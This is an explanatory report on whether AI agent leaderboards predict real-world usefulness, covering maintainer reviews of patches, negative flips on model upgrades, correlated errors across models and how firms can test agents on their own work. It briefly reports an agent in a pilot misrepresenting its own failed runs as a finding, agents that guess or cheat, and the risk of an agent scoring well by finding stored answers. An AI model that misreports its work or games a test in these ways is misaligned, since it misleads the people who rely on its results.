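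The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections must therefore reflect differences of taste between reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to fix the original problem, which were failures the tests had missed.

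The gap also remained after several checks. It appeared in all three projects and was about as large when a patch needed to be only 80% of the way to an acceptable change. METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, but OpenAI found that good work fails some of SWE-bench's tests. When the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one, and correcting for this changed little.

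Other features of the study make the 24 points a poor estimate for a firm that uses agents today. Human contributors normally revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it, but the agents had only one attempt. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. But it also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches look better. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

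Five models attempted the same 95 problems, so the study also allows a comparison of their ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, Claude Opus 4 on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model, according to the trade publication LeadDev. In the least favorable case for the newest model, they would have rejected two-thirds of its patches and half of the oldest model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 21 accepted patches to 15.

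The top three models could have finished in any order. METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, which could easily put it behind Claude Opus 4, which passed the tests on one fewer problem. But with about 60 passing patches per model, the difference between accepting a third of them and accepting half is only about two standard errors. The study therefore gives a plausible reason why the test ranking might be wrong, but doesn't establish that it is.

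Merge rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores. If so, newer models are still better than older ones, but by less than their scores suggest. The evidence is weak, since the standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### A benchmark that grades like a maintainer

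One response to this gap is to put maintainers' standards into the test. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks based on projects they maintain. Each task took its developer over 40 hours. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how software tests, written criteria and other checks assess whether a solution is correct, well tested, limited to what the task needs and consistent with the project's style.

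The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. Its tasks require changes to 67% more files than those in version 1.1. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Other solutions earn a weighted share of the available points.

The instructions also leave more for the agent to work out than those of most coding tests. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part. An agent that fixes only the first has followed the instructions, but a maintainer would expect it to fix both.

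Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. No solution can score above 100%, so an average of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the model's solutions passed all the blocking criteria. The share could be much higher if many of those solutions lost points on lesser criteria, so the score isn't the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

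Cognition also compared eight models on the old and new versions, each at its best effort setting:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 1st, unchanged |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 2nd, unchanged |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 3rd to 6th |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 4th to 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 5th to 4th |
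| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 6th to 5th |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 7th to 8th |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 8th to 7th |

All the scores fell, but the order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two columns. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell the most in rank. On version 1.1, only 3 points separated third place from sixth. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main set in that version has 100 tasks, too few to settle such small differences, so SWE-2's third place may have been partly luck.

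The models' scores were also further apart on the harder tasks. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about the same margin on both versions (5.8 and 6.2 points), so the extra training still helped. But Grok 4.7's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 3.4 points to 10.9, so it overtook SWE-2.

The same company's Terminal-Bench results are more extreme. On version 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On the much harder version 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. A firm with difficult work would have learned very little from the version 2.1 scores.

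FrontierCode is probably closer to a maintainer's judgment than SWE-bench is, but it is still a benchmark. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info", meaning its reviewers couldn't reach a verdict on the test's quality. Repeating METR's review with solutions to FrontierCode's tasks would directly check whether higher scores go with more merges.

### When a person uses the model's answer

A model's answer often has to pass through a person before it affects anything, and much can go wrong at that stage. In a 2026 randomized study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

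When the models handled the medical scenarios alone, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from the several they were given.

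The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. A newer model may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but a test that gives the model the full scenario can't measure that improvement, because nobody has to describe the symptoms to it.

This is strong evidence of a level error for the models tested. Random assignment also makes the comparison between the models fair, but three models give only three pairs to compare, too few to show whether test scores generally predict which model will help people most.

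### Office work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

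*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. It also reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it in that state.

An agent can easily have a fairly high average score without producing any acceptable work. If a task had ten criteria and an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Real criteria aren't independent, and some matter more than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a report could meet many criteria and still mislead its readers.

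The 65% also doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score.

Success rates are lower still on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports July results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. These rates are lower than Epoch's 65% partly because Epoch gives credit for each criterion met, while the Remote Labor Index reports success on whole projects.

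In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, yet they roughly tied on Epoch's office tasks. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the test could easily miss a modest difference, so the tie doesn't necessarily mean the index ranked them in the wrong order. The larger differences on the tasks did match the public rankings, with the leading closed models ahead of the open-weight ones.

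Epoch repeated the test in November with the two models at the top of its index. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard for employees, and nor did the other four models. Epoch therefore couldn't hand these tasks over unchecked to either of the top two, though one could have fallen short by much more than the other.

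### What would show that the order is wrong?

An overall ranking is most likely to put agents in the wrong order when a buyer is choosing one for a single kind of work. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Similarly, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, but call it bad at software engineering. Both comparisons rest on tests, so they suggest that an overall ranking might mislead a software firm, but don't show that it does.

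To show that benchmark scores predict results in real work, researchers would need to give several agents the same real cases under the same conditions and record what the people who needed the work did with it. A study that compares a company's work before and after it adopts one agent can show whether that agent helped, but not whether a lower-ranked one would have helped more.

METR's review of patches comes closest to the right design, but it was too small to separate the leading models. If maintainers merge about a quarter of each agent's patches, a study of 95 problems can separate two agents only when their merge rates differ by about 9 points, according to the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 830 problems. With five agents that pass the tests as often as METR's did, maintainers would have to review more than 2,000 patches. METR's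 reviewed 296.

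## When does following the ranking cause harm?

Even a ranking that orders agents correctly by success rate can lead a buyer to choose the wrong one, because some failures cost far more than others. In this invented example, a firm can give 1,000 tasks to Agent A, which ranks higher, or to Agent B. A success earns $10, an ordinary failure costs $20, and a severe failure, such as a large payment to the wrong person, costs $5,000. Severe failures make up 10% of A's failures and 1% of B's.

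| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 920 | 880 |
| Ordinary failures | 72 | 118.8 |
| Severe failures | 8 | 1.2 |
| Income from successes | $9,200 | $8,800 |
| Cost of ordinary failures | $1,440 | $2,376 |
| Cost of severe failures | $40,000 | $6,000 |
| Result | −$32,240 | +$424 |

To find where the choice flips, let x be the share of A's failures that are severe. Then

A's result = 9,200 − 80 × (5,000x + 20 × (1 − x)) = 7,600 − 398,400x.

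This equals B's $424 when x is about 0.018. A is the better choice only if fewer than 1.8% of its failures are severe, or about 1.4 severe failures per 1,000 tasks. Its 40 extra successes per 1,000 tasks are worth $1,200, since each earns $10 and avoids a $20 loss. One extra severe failure in about 4,150 tasks would cancel this gain, and a benchmark with 500 tasks can't measure a difference that small.

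Supervision can reverse the choice again. If a clerk caught every severe failure in time, so that each cost only $20, A would earn $7,600 and B $6,400 before the clerk's wages. A with a clerk would beat B without one if checking cost less than about $7 per task. The loss in the example therefore comes as much from letting A work unchecked as from choosing it.

Rare but severe errors happen in practice. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long document work in 52 professional fields and found that even leading models corrupted 25% of the content on average, through sparse errors that built up unnoticed. Higher-ranked agents don't necessarily make worse errors. In the Princeton team's reliability tests, more accurate agents generally had better safety scores, so a contrast as sharp as the one between A and B is probably unusual. But the top agents differ widely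 in how often they guess or cheat, and a firm whose mistakes cost $5,000 can't tell from an agent's rank how often it will do either.

### Giving an agent too many tasks

A buyer can also choose a good agent and then give it tasks it does badly, a mistake known as over-delegation. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain how a better model can make this more likely. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but a user who sees it solve advanced problems may assume it can do all of mathematics and give it all three kinds of problem. If these are equally common, that user gets wrong answers to a third of them, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

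Vafa and colleagues then measured how people draw such conclusions. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments and trained a small language model to predict them. They compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, using the score

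y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's belief that the model will be right, and α is the weight given to mistakes. They averaged this over many questions and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, a person should use the model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right. With α at 99, they should wait until they are 99% sure.

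GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the effect was small. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, and with 500 pairs of questions per model, some of that difference may be due to chance. The models are also long out of date. Participants never learned which model they were judging, so they based their beliefs on its answers, not its reputation.

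A later experiment shows that confidence in an AI can carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and fixed its accuracy separately for each task. Participants who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more, although its accuracy there was different. They then revised their beliefs only about half as fast as the evidence justified. Whether they accepted the AI's answer or did the work themselves depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was.

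An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. The expectation is partly reasonable, since models that lead on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But that correlation only compares models with each other. The best available model for both coding and claims letters could complete 90% of the coding tasks correctly and only 40% of the letters. A manager who had seen only its code would give it both kinds of work.

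It is less certain whether a public rank produces this kind of confidence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several older studies in which people relied more on a system when they received information about its accuracy. Those studies mostly concerned software that advises on a single kind of decision. Their findings make it plausible that people delegate too much to an agent because of its rank, but there seems to be no experiment that shows people an agent's leaderboard rank and records which tasks they then give it.

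### Switching to a new leader

When a firm replaces its agent with a new one that has taken first place, the new agent may fail on cases that the old one handled, even if it succeeds more often on average. Researchers call such a case a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from the open-weight model Qwen. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, version 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but version 3 chose the howler monkey.

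Average scores hide these losses, because the change in a score is the share of cases newly solved minus the share newly failed. A 3-point gain could mean that the new agent gains 3% of all cases and loses none, or that it gains 23% and loses 20%.

Measured losses vary widely. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of several models, using the same instructions, on grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared their grades with human ones. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of the grades from right to wrong, compared with 28.0% when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

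Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right, but it must be a share of all grades. GPT-4o mini was right in 56% to 60% of cases, and GPT-5 mini scored 20 to 22 points lower. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered the score by at most about 17 points. Switching to GPT-5 mini therefore lost nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right.

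The same switch had a different result when the models first had to check each passage against a list of questions. GPT-5 mini then scored higher than GPT-4o mini, and only 11.5% of grades went from right to wrong. For small updates, though, the list usually led to more of these losses. Whether a newer model is an improvement can therefore depend on the instructions a firm wrote for its old one.

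Some flips are only random variation between attempts. To allow for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two versions each of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. A question counted as changed only if the difference exceeded an estimate of the usual variation. Both newer versions scored higher on average, by 1.6 and 2.8 points, but the newer Llama did worse on 10.3% of questions and the newer Qwen on 12.7%. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, so a law firm that upgraded Qwen for its better average would have lost accuracy on legal questions.

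These were small models, and Cacioli's counts for Llama aren't fully consistent, since another passage implies that 13.5% of questions got worse. Cacioli notes that swapping the version labels at random could have produced as many losses for Qwen, but that check appears to test only whether losses were unusually common compared with gains. The changes were too large to be mostly luck, since the typical shift among Qwen's changed questions was nine attempts out of ten.

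Whether a switch does harm depends on how the gains compare with the losses:

| Switch | Test | Cases that got better | Cases that got worse | Better cases per worse case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Grading search results | 21.8% | 6.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Exam questions | 15.3% | 12.7% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Exam questions | 11.0% | 10.3% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Grading search results | About 7% | 28.0% | 0.25 |

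The last column gives the break-even point for each upgrade. Upgrading Qwen is worthwhile only if a newly failed case does less than 1.2 times as much harm as a newly solved case does good. A new failure often does more harm than that, because the firm has arranged its supervision around the old agent. Suppose the old agent fails on 200 of 1,000 letters, all of kinds that a clerk already checks. The new agent fails on only 170, but nobody checks 50 of those any more. Until the firm notices, the number of bad letters that reach customers rises from 0 to 50.

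A narrow lead on a leaderboard is probably the worst reason to switch agents. *MUSCLE* (2024), an early study of negative flips (cases where a new model does worse than the old one), found more of them when the new model was only slightly better overall. The rate exceeded 60% in some cases, although the study included a summarization task in which even a small drop in score could count as a flip.

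New models can also break a working process without getting the answer wrong. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task required Python. A person could easily correct either, but a program that requires a fixed format would stop. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) replaced the model inside an agent, left its other files unchanged, and found that some replacements significantly changed how well the agent followed its rules, while others had no measurable effect.

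One possible safeguard is to keep the old model for the cases where the new one is likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one of the three upgrades they highlight but brought no clear gain in the other two, because the old model also failed on cases the new one would have solved. Their best warning signs varied with the task and the upgrade, and measuring them requires access to a model's internal calculations, which closed models don't provide.

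### When many buyers share one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared ranking can also hurt buyers as a group, even if it is more accurate than the judgment each would otherwise use. In their hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can make its own list or use an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms.

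An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Every list is either in the correct order or exactly reversed. A firm's own list is correct 70% of the time and the shared list 80% of the time. On average, a firm's hire is then worth:

| | Competitor uses its own list | Competitor uses the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 5.13 | 4.82 |
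| Firm uses the shared list | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm is better off using the shared list, whatever its competitor does. But if both use it, each gets 5.00 on average, less than the 5.13 each would get if both used their own lists. The shared list is wrong 20% of the time, and both firms then miss the best candidate. With separate lists, both miss that candidate only when both lists are wrong, which happens 9% of the time.

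Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any accuracy of the firms' own lists, given two conditions. One is that when two independent lists disagree about first place, the first candidate on a list is better on average than the second. The other is that a firm choosing second gets a better candidate if its competitor used a less accurate list. The proof works as follows:

1. Suppose the shared list is only as accurate as a firm's own. A firm whose competitor uses the shared list then does better with its own, because a fresh opinion is worth more than the second name on a list that has already supplied one hire.
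2. Make the shared list more accurate until that firm no longer cares which list it uses.
3. At this point, both firms using the shared list do exactly as well as a firm that uses its own list against a competitor with the shared one. That firm would do better still if its competitor switched to a weaker list of its own. So both firms would gain if both used their own lists.
4. Make the shared list very slightly more accurate. Each firm now strictly prefers it, but both would still be better off without it.

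The theorem doesn't imply that every shared list does harm. In the example, sharing does harm only if the list is correct between about 78% and 83% of the time. If it were correct 90% of the time, each firm's hire would be worth 5.50 on average, and sharing would help both firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can become in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

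The theorem applies to choosing AI agents only by analogy. Once a firm hires a candidate, nobody else can, but thousands of firms can use the same model at once. No firm has to settle for the second-best model because a competitor chose first, so the mechanism in the proof doesn't apply. The loss of independent judgment does carry over. If the top-ranked agent isn't the best one for claims letters, every insurer that follows the leaderboard makes the same mistake, and fewer of them try the agent that would have done better.

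People who deal with several of these firms could suffer more. Suppose three insurers each wrongly turn down 5% of applicants. If their errors are independent, one applicant in 8,000 gets three wrong rejections. If all three use the same agent and it makes the same errors everywhere, one in 20 does. Each insurer's error rate is 5% in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

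Choosing different models protects against shared errors only if the models fail on different cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

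Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that uses the top two models on a leaderboard to check each other may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked applicants at random instead, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so part of the difference may be justified.

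Another result from the same study favors following the ranking. Kim and colleagues compared the models' choices with human ratings of the applicants and found that firms got the best hires when each used a recent, highly accurate model, even though those models made more similar errors than randomly selected ones would have. Among the AI-based markets, firms got the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

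How to interpret the agreement is disputed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, adjusting for differences in question difficulty. Most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models themselves, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will attribute their similarity to hard questions. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. Two of the three had worked on the earlier studies, Garg with Kim and Raghavan with Kleinberg.

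If a firm wants one model to check another, the second adds little if it fails on the same cases, whatever the reason. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four coding models each completed 43 of 61 tasks. Any two of them had different results on 6 to 14 tasks. At least one model completed each of 51 tasks, but all four failed on the other ten. If their failures had been independent, all four would have failed together on fewer than one task on average. Using all four models instead of one could have completed up to eight more tasks, provided that someone could recognize the correct version each time.

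Models also make shared errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Using several copies of one model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. The standard formula is

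effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation between their errors. With ten copies and the measured correlation of 0.68, this gives 1.4. A hundred copies would barely raise it to 1.5.

Still, agents that share a model don't always fail together. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), pairs of agents with the same model attempted the same task, and in 19% of pairs one agent was right and the other wrong. About 30% of all answers were wrong or missing. If the agents had failed independently at that rate, only one would have been right in roughly 42% of pairs. Two insurers with the same model would therefore share many of their errors but not all, so the one-in-20 figure for three wrong rejections is an upper limit.

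### Have firms converged on one model?

Usage is much more concentrated within individual firms than across the market as a whole. In Demirer and colleagues' Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were trying out alternatives rather than relying on several models for different tasks.

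Firms did not all converge on the first-ranked model in 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point that year, and the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. Most usage also went to models well below the top of the intelligence rankings.

In the January 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 78% of large companies had OpenAI models in production, and OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Models from one company tend to make similar errors, so reliance on one vendor is a more likely source of shared failures than reliance on any single model. But OpenAI's lead may be due more to its early start than to rankings, because the survey found OpenAI strongest in uses that companies had adopted first, such as general chatbots.

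### Are there documented cases?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a firm choosing an agent because of its public rank and being harmed by that choice. The stories in circulation don't name a company, so nobody can check them. A convincing case would need a record of why the firm chose the agent, evidence of the damage, and some reason to think another available agent would have done better. A failure by a highly ranked agent isn't enough, because the firm may have chosen it for its price, its brand or its results in the firm's own trial.

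Two well-known episodes come close to showing harm from following the ranking. Meta never released the version of Llama 4 Maverick that placed second in the arena, but no company has publicly said that it bought Maverick because of that rank and regretted it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew older models such as GPT-4o without warning. Familiar workflows broke, according to Hron (2025), the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, and OpenAI restored access to older models within days. Switching caused harm here, but OpenAI made the switch, not its customers.

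The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the harm is rare. Firms seldom publish their reasons for choosing a supplier, and they have little reason to advertise a bad choice. A firm that picked the top-ranked agent may also never find out that a lower-ranked one would have suited it better.

### The cost of ignoring the ranking

A buyer who distrusts rankings can also lose money by keeping a much weaker system. In the first example, a third agent, Agent C, might succeed on 600 of every 1,000 tasks, with 1% of its failures being severe, the same share as Agent B's. It would earn $6,000, but its 396 ordinary failures would cost $7,920 and its four severe ones $20,000, for a net loss of $21,920. C's failures are no worse than B's on average, but C has more than three times as many.

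Older models often become cheaper when a successor appears, but Yu and colleagues warn against going back to one to save money. In their test, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 turned 21.8% of all grades from right to wrong and only 6.7% from wrong to right. Many companies keep an older model because it still works well enough, but newer models have also tended to break fewer rules, so these companies may miss improvements in safety as well as accuracy.

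Which mistake is worse depends mainly on the size of the gap. A lead of 30 points usually carries over to a firm's own work, and switching can still help despite many negative flips. If a new agent gains 35% of cases and loses 5%, the switch does net harm only if each new failure does more than seven times as much harm as each new success does good. A lead of 2 points may be luck. Even if it is real, it could consist of 12% gained and 10% lost, and then the threshold falls to 1.2 times. An insurer therefore has good reason to try the leader soon if its current agent is 30 points behind, but if the gap is 2 points, it can wait until it knows which letters the leader would get wrong.

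## How can an organization test agents on its own work?

An insurer can test an agent on letters that clerks have already answered to see which ones it gets wrong. Such an internal evaluation uses the organization's own tasks and standard of success. It costs much more than reading a leaderboard, so it makes sense to use rankings to choose a handful of candidates and spend the testing budget on those.

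### Choosing the candidates and the tasks

An organization should draw its shortlist from the leading tier of the benchmark that most resembles its work. Several of the medical leaderboards reviewed in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) rely heavily on exam questions, while MedHELM covers 121 clinical tasks in five categories, including administration and workflow. A hospital that wants help with paperwork would do better to start with MedHELM. Sayed and Schuldt don't think a leaderboard should be the only basis for choosing a model, and also recommend reading its model card, where the developer states intended uses and known limitations.

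The insurer should add its current agent to the shortlist, along with some of the clerks' own letters. METR's study found that reviewers reject some human work too, so the clerks' letters set a realistic standard.

The test letters should be a random sample from recent months, because employees who pick cases themselves may choose the ones that come to mind easily. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. Some reported testing only the "happy path", where everything goes as expected.

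A random sample contains few of the rare cases that cost the most, however. If large claims make up 2% of letters, 200 random letters will include about four. The insurer can instead test 150 ordinary letters and 50 about large claims, then weight the results by their real shares. Suppose an agent gets 95% of the ordinary letters right and 70% of the others. Its expected success rate on the real mix is

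0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 70% = 94.5%,

while a plain average over the 200 test letters would be about 89%. The 70% is probably the most useful of these figures, since it is a good reason to leave large claims to a person.

An agent that makes no severe errors on 50 rare cases may still make them occasionally. After n cases without a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 6% after 50 cases and 1% after 300.

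### Setting the standard and running the test

The insurer should define success before it sees any results. Otherwise people can adjust the definition to suit the agent they already prefer. One practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues starts with the things that must not happen, turns them into requirements, and links every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the product didn't meet. For claims letters, one requirement might be that the amount matches the file, and another that the letter never promises cover that the policy excludes.

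The written standard should also state the decision that follows from each result. For example, an agent might qualify for a trial on current letters only if experts accept at least 90% of its test letters and none contains a wrong payment.

Each candidate should run exactly as it would in use, with the same scaffold, tools, permissions, effort setting and host. The formulas from Hardy and colleagues imply that adding letters to the test can then always make the order clearer, which isn't true of a test that ranks models in general.

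The agents should work in a copy of the insurer's systems so they can't send anything to customers. The copy must not contain the clerks' replies, or an agent might find them and score well without doing the work.

Running the agent several times on some of the letters can't replace a larger sample, but it shows which letters the agent gets right only sometimes. A clerk will have to keep checking letters of that kind.

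If experts don't have time to grade every letter, an AI judge can grade them all while the experts check some of its verdicts. Suppose the judge passes 360 of an agent's 400 letters. The experts read all 40 that it failed and accept ten of them. They then read a random 60 of the 360 that it passed and reject six, or 10%. This suggests that about 324 of the 360 are really acceptable, so the corrected success rate is

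(324 + 10) / 400 = 83.5%,

with a margin of error of about 7 points, because so much depends on the 60 letters. The experts need to check each agent's letters separately, since a judge that is more lenient with one agent can reverse the order. They also shouldn't know which agent wrote a letter.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, and only one of them succeeds on a share d of those tasks. If the better agent's true success rate is higher by a gap g, the number of tasks needed to detect the gap is about

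n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g².

A lead of 1.96 standard errors is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured lead would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. The additional 0.84 raises the chance of detecting the gap, called the power of the test, from 50% to 80%. The term d − g² is the variance of the difference between the agents' results on a single task.

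If the agents disagree on 15% of tasks, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 460 tasks, and a 10-point gap about 110. Doubling the disagreement would roughly double both numbers, because more of the difference between the agents would be due to luck. The insurer can estimate the disagreement from a first batch of about 50 letters.

Many organizations don't have 460 suitable tasks, or can't afford to grade them. But they often have to choose an agent anyway, and then the useful question is how often a smaller test would favor the right one. For a true gap of 5 points and 15% disagreement, the approximate chances are:

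| Tasks | Chance that the lead is statistically significant | Chance that the better agent scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Under 15% | 82% |
| 100 | 25% | 90% |
| 200 | 45% | 97% |
| 460 | 80% | Over 99% |

A small firm choosing its first agent can test two candidates on 100 tasks and take the higher scorer. This choice will be right about nine times in ten, even though the lead will usually not be statistically significant. A firm that already has a working agent should ask for stronger evidence, because switching costs money and causes new failures.

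A small test can also eliminate a bad candidate. If the insurer needs a success rate of 90% and an agent fails on 15 of 50 letters, the insurer can drop it immediately. An agent that met the standard would fail on that many letters in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

How much testing is worthwhile depends mainly on the volume of work. If each correct letter saves the insurer $8, an agent that is 5 percentage points more accurate is worth $40,000 more over 100,000 letters. Over 1,000 letters it is worth only $400 more, which wouldn't pay for many hours of an expert's time.

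### Choosing with few labeled examples

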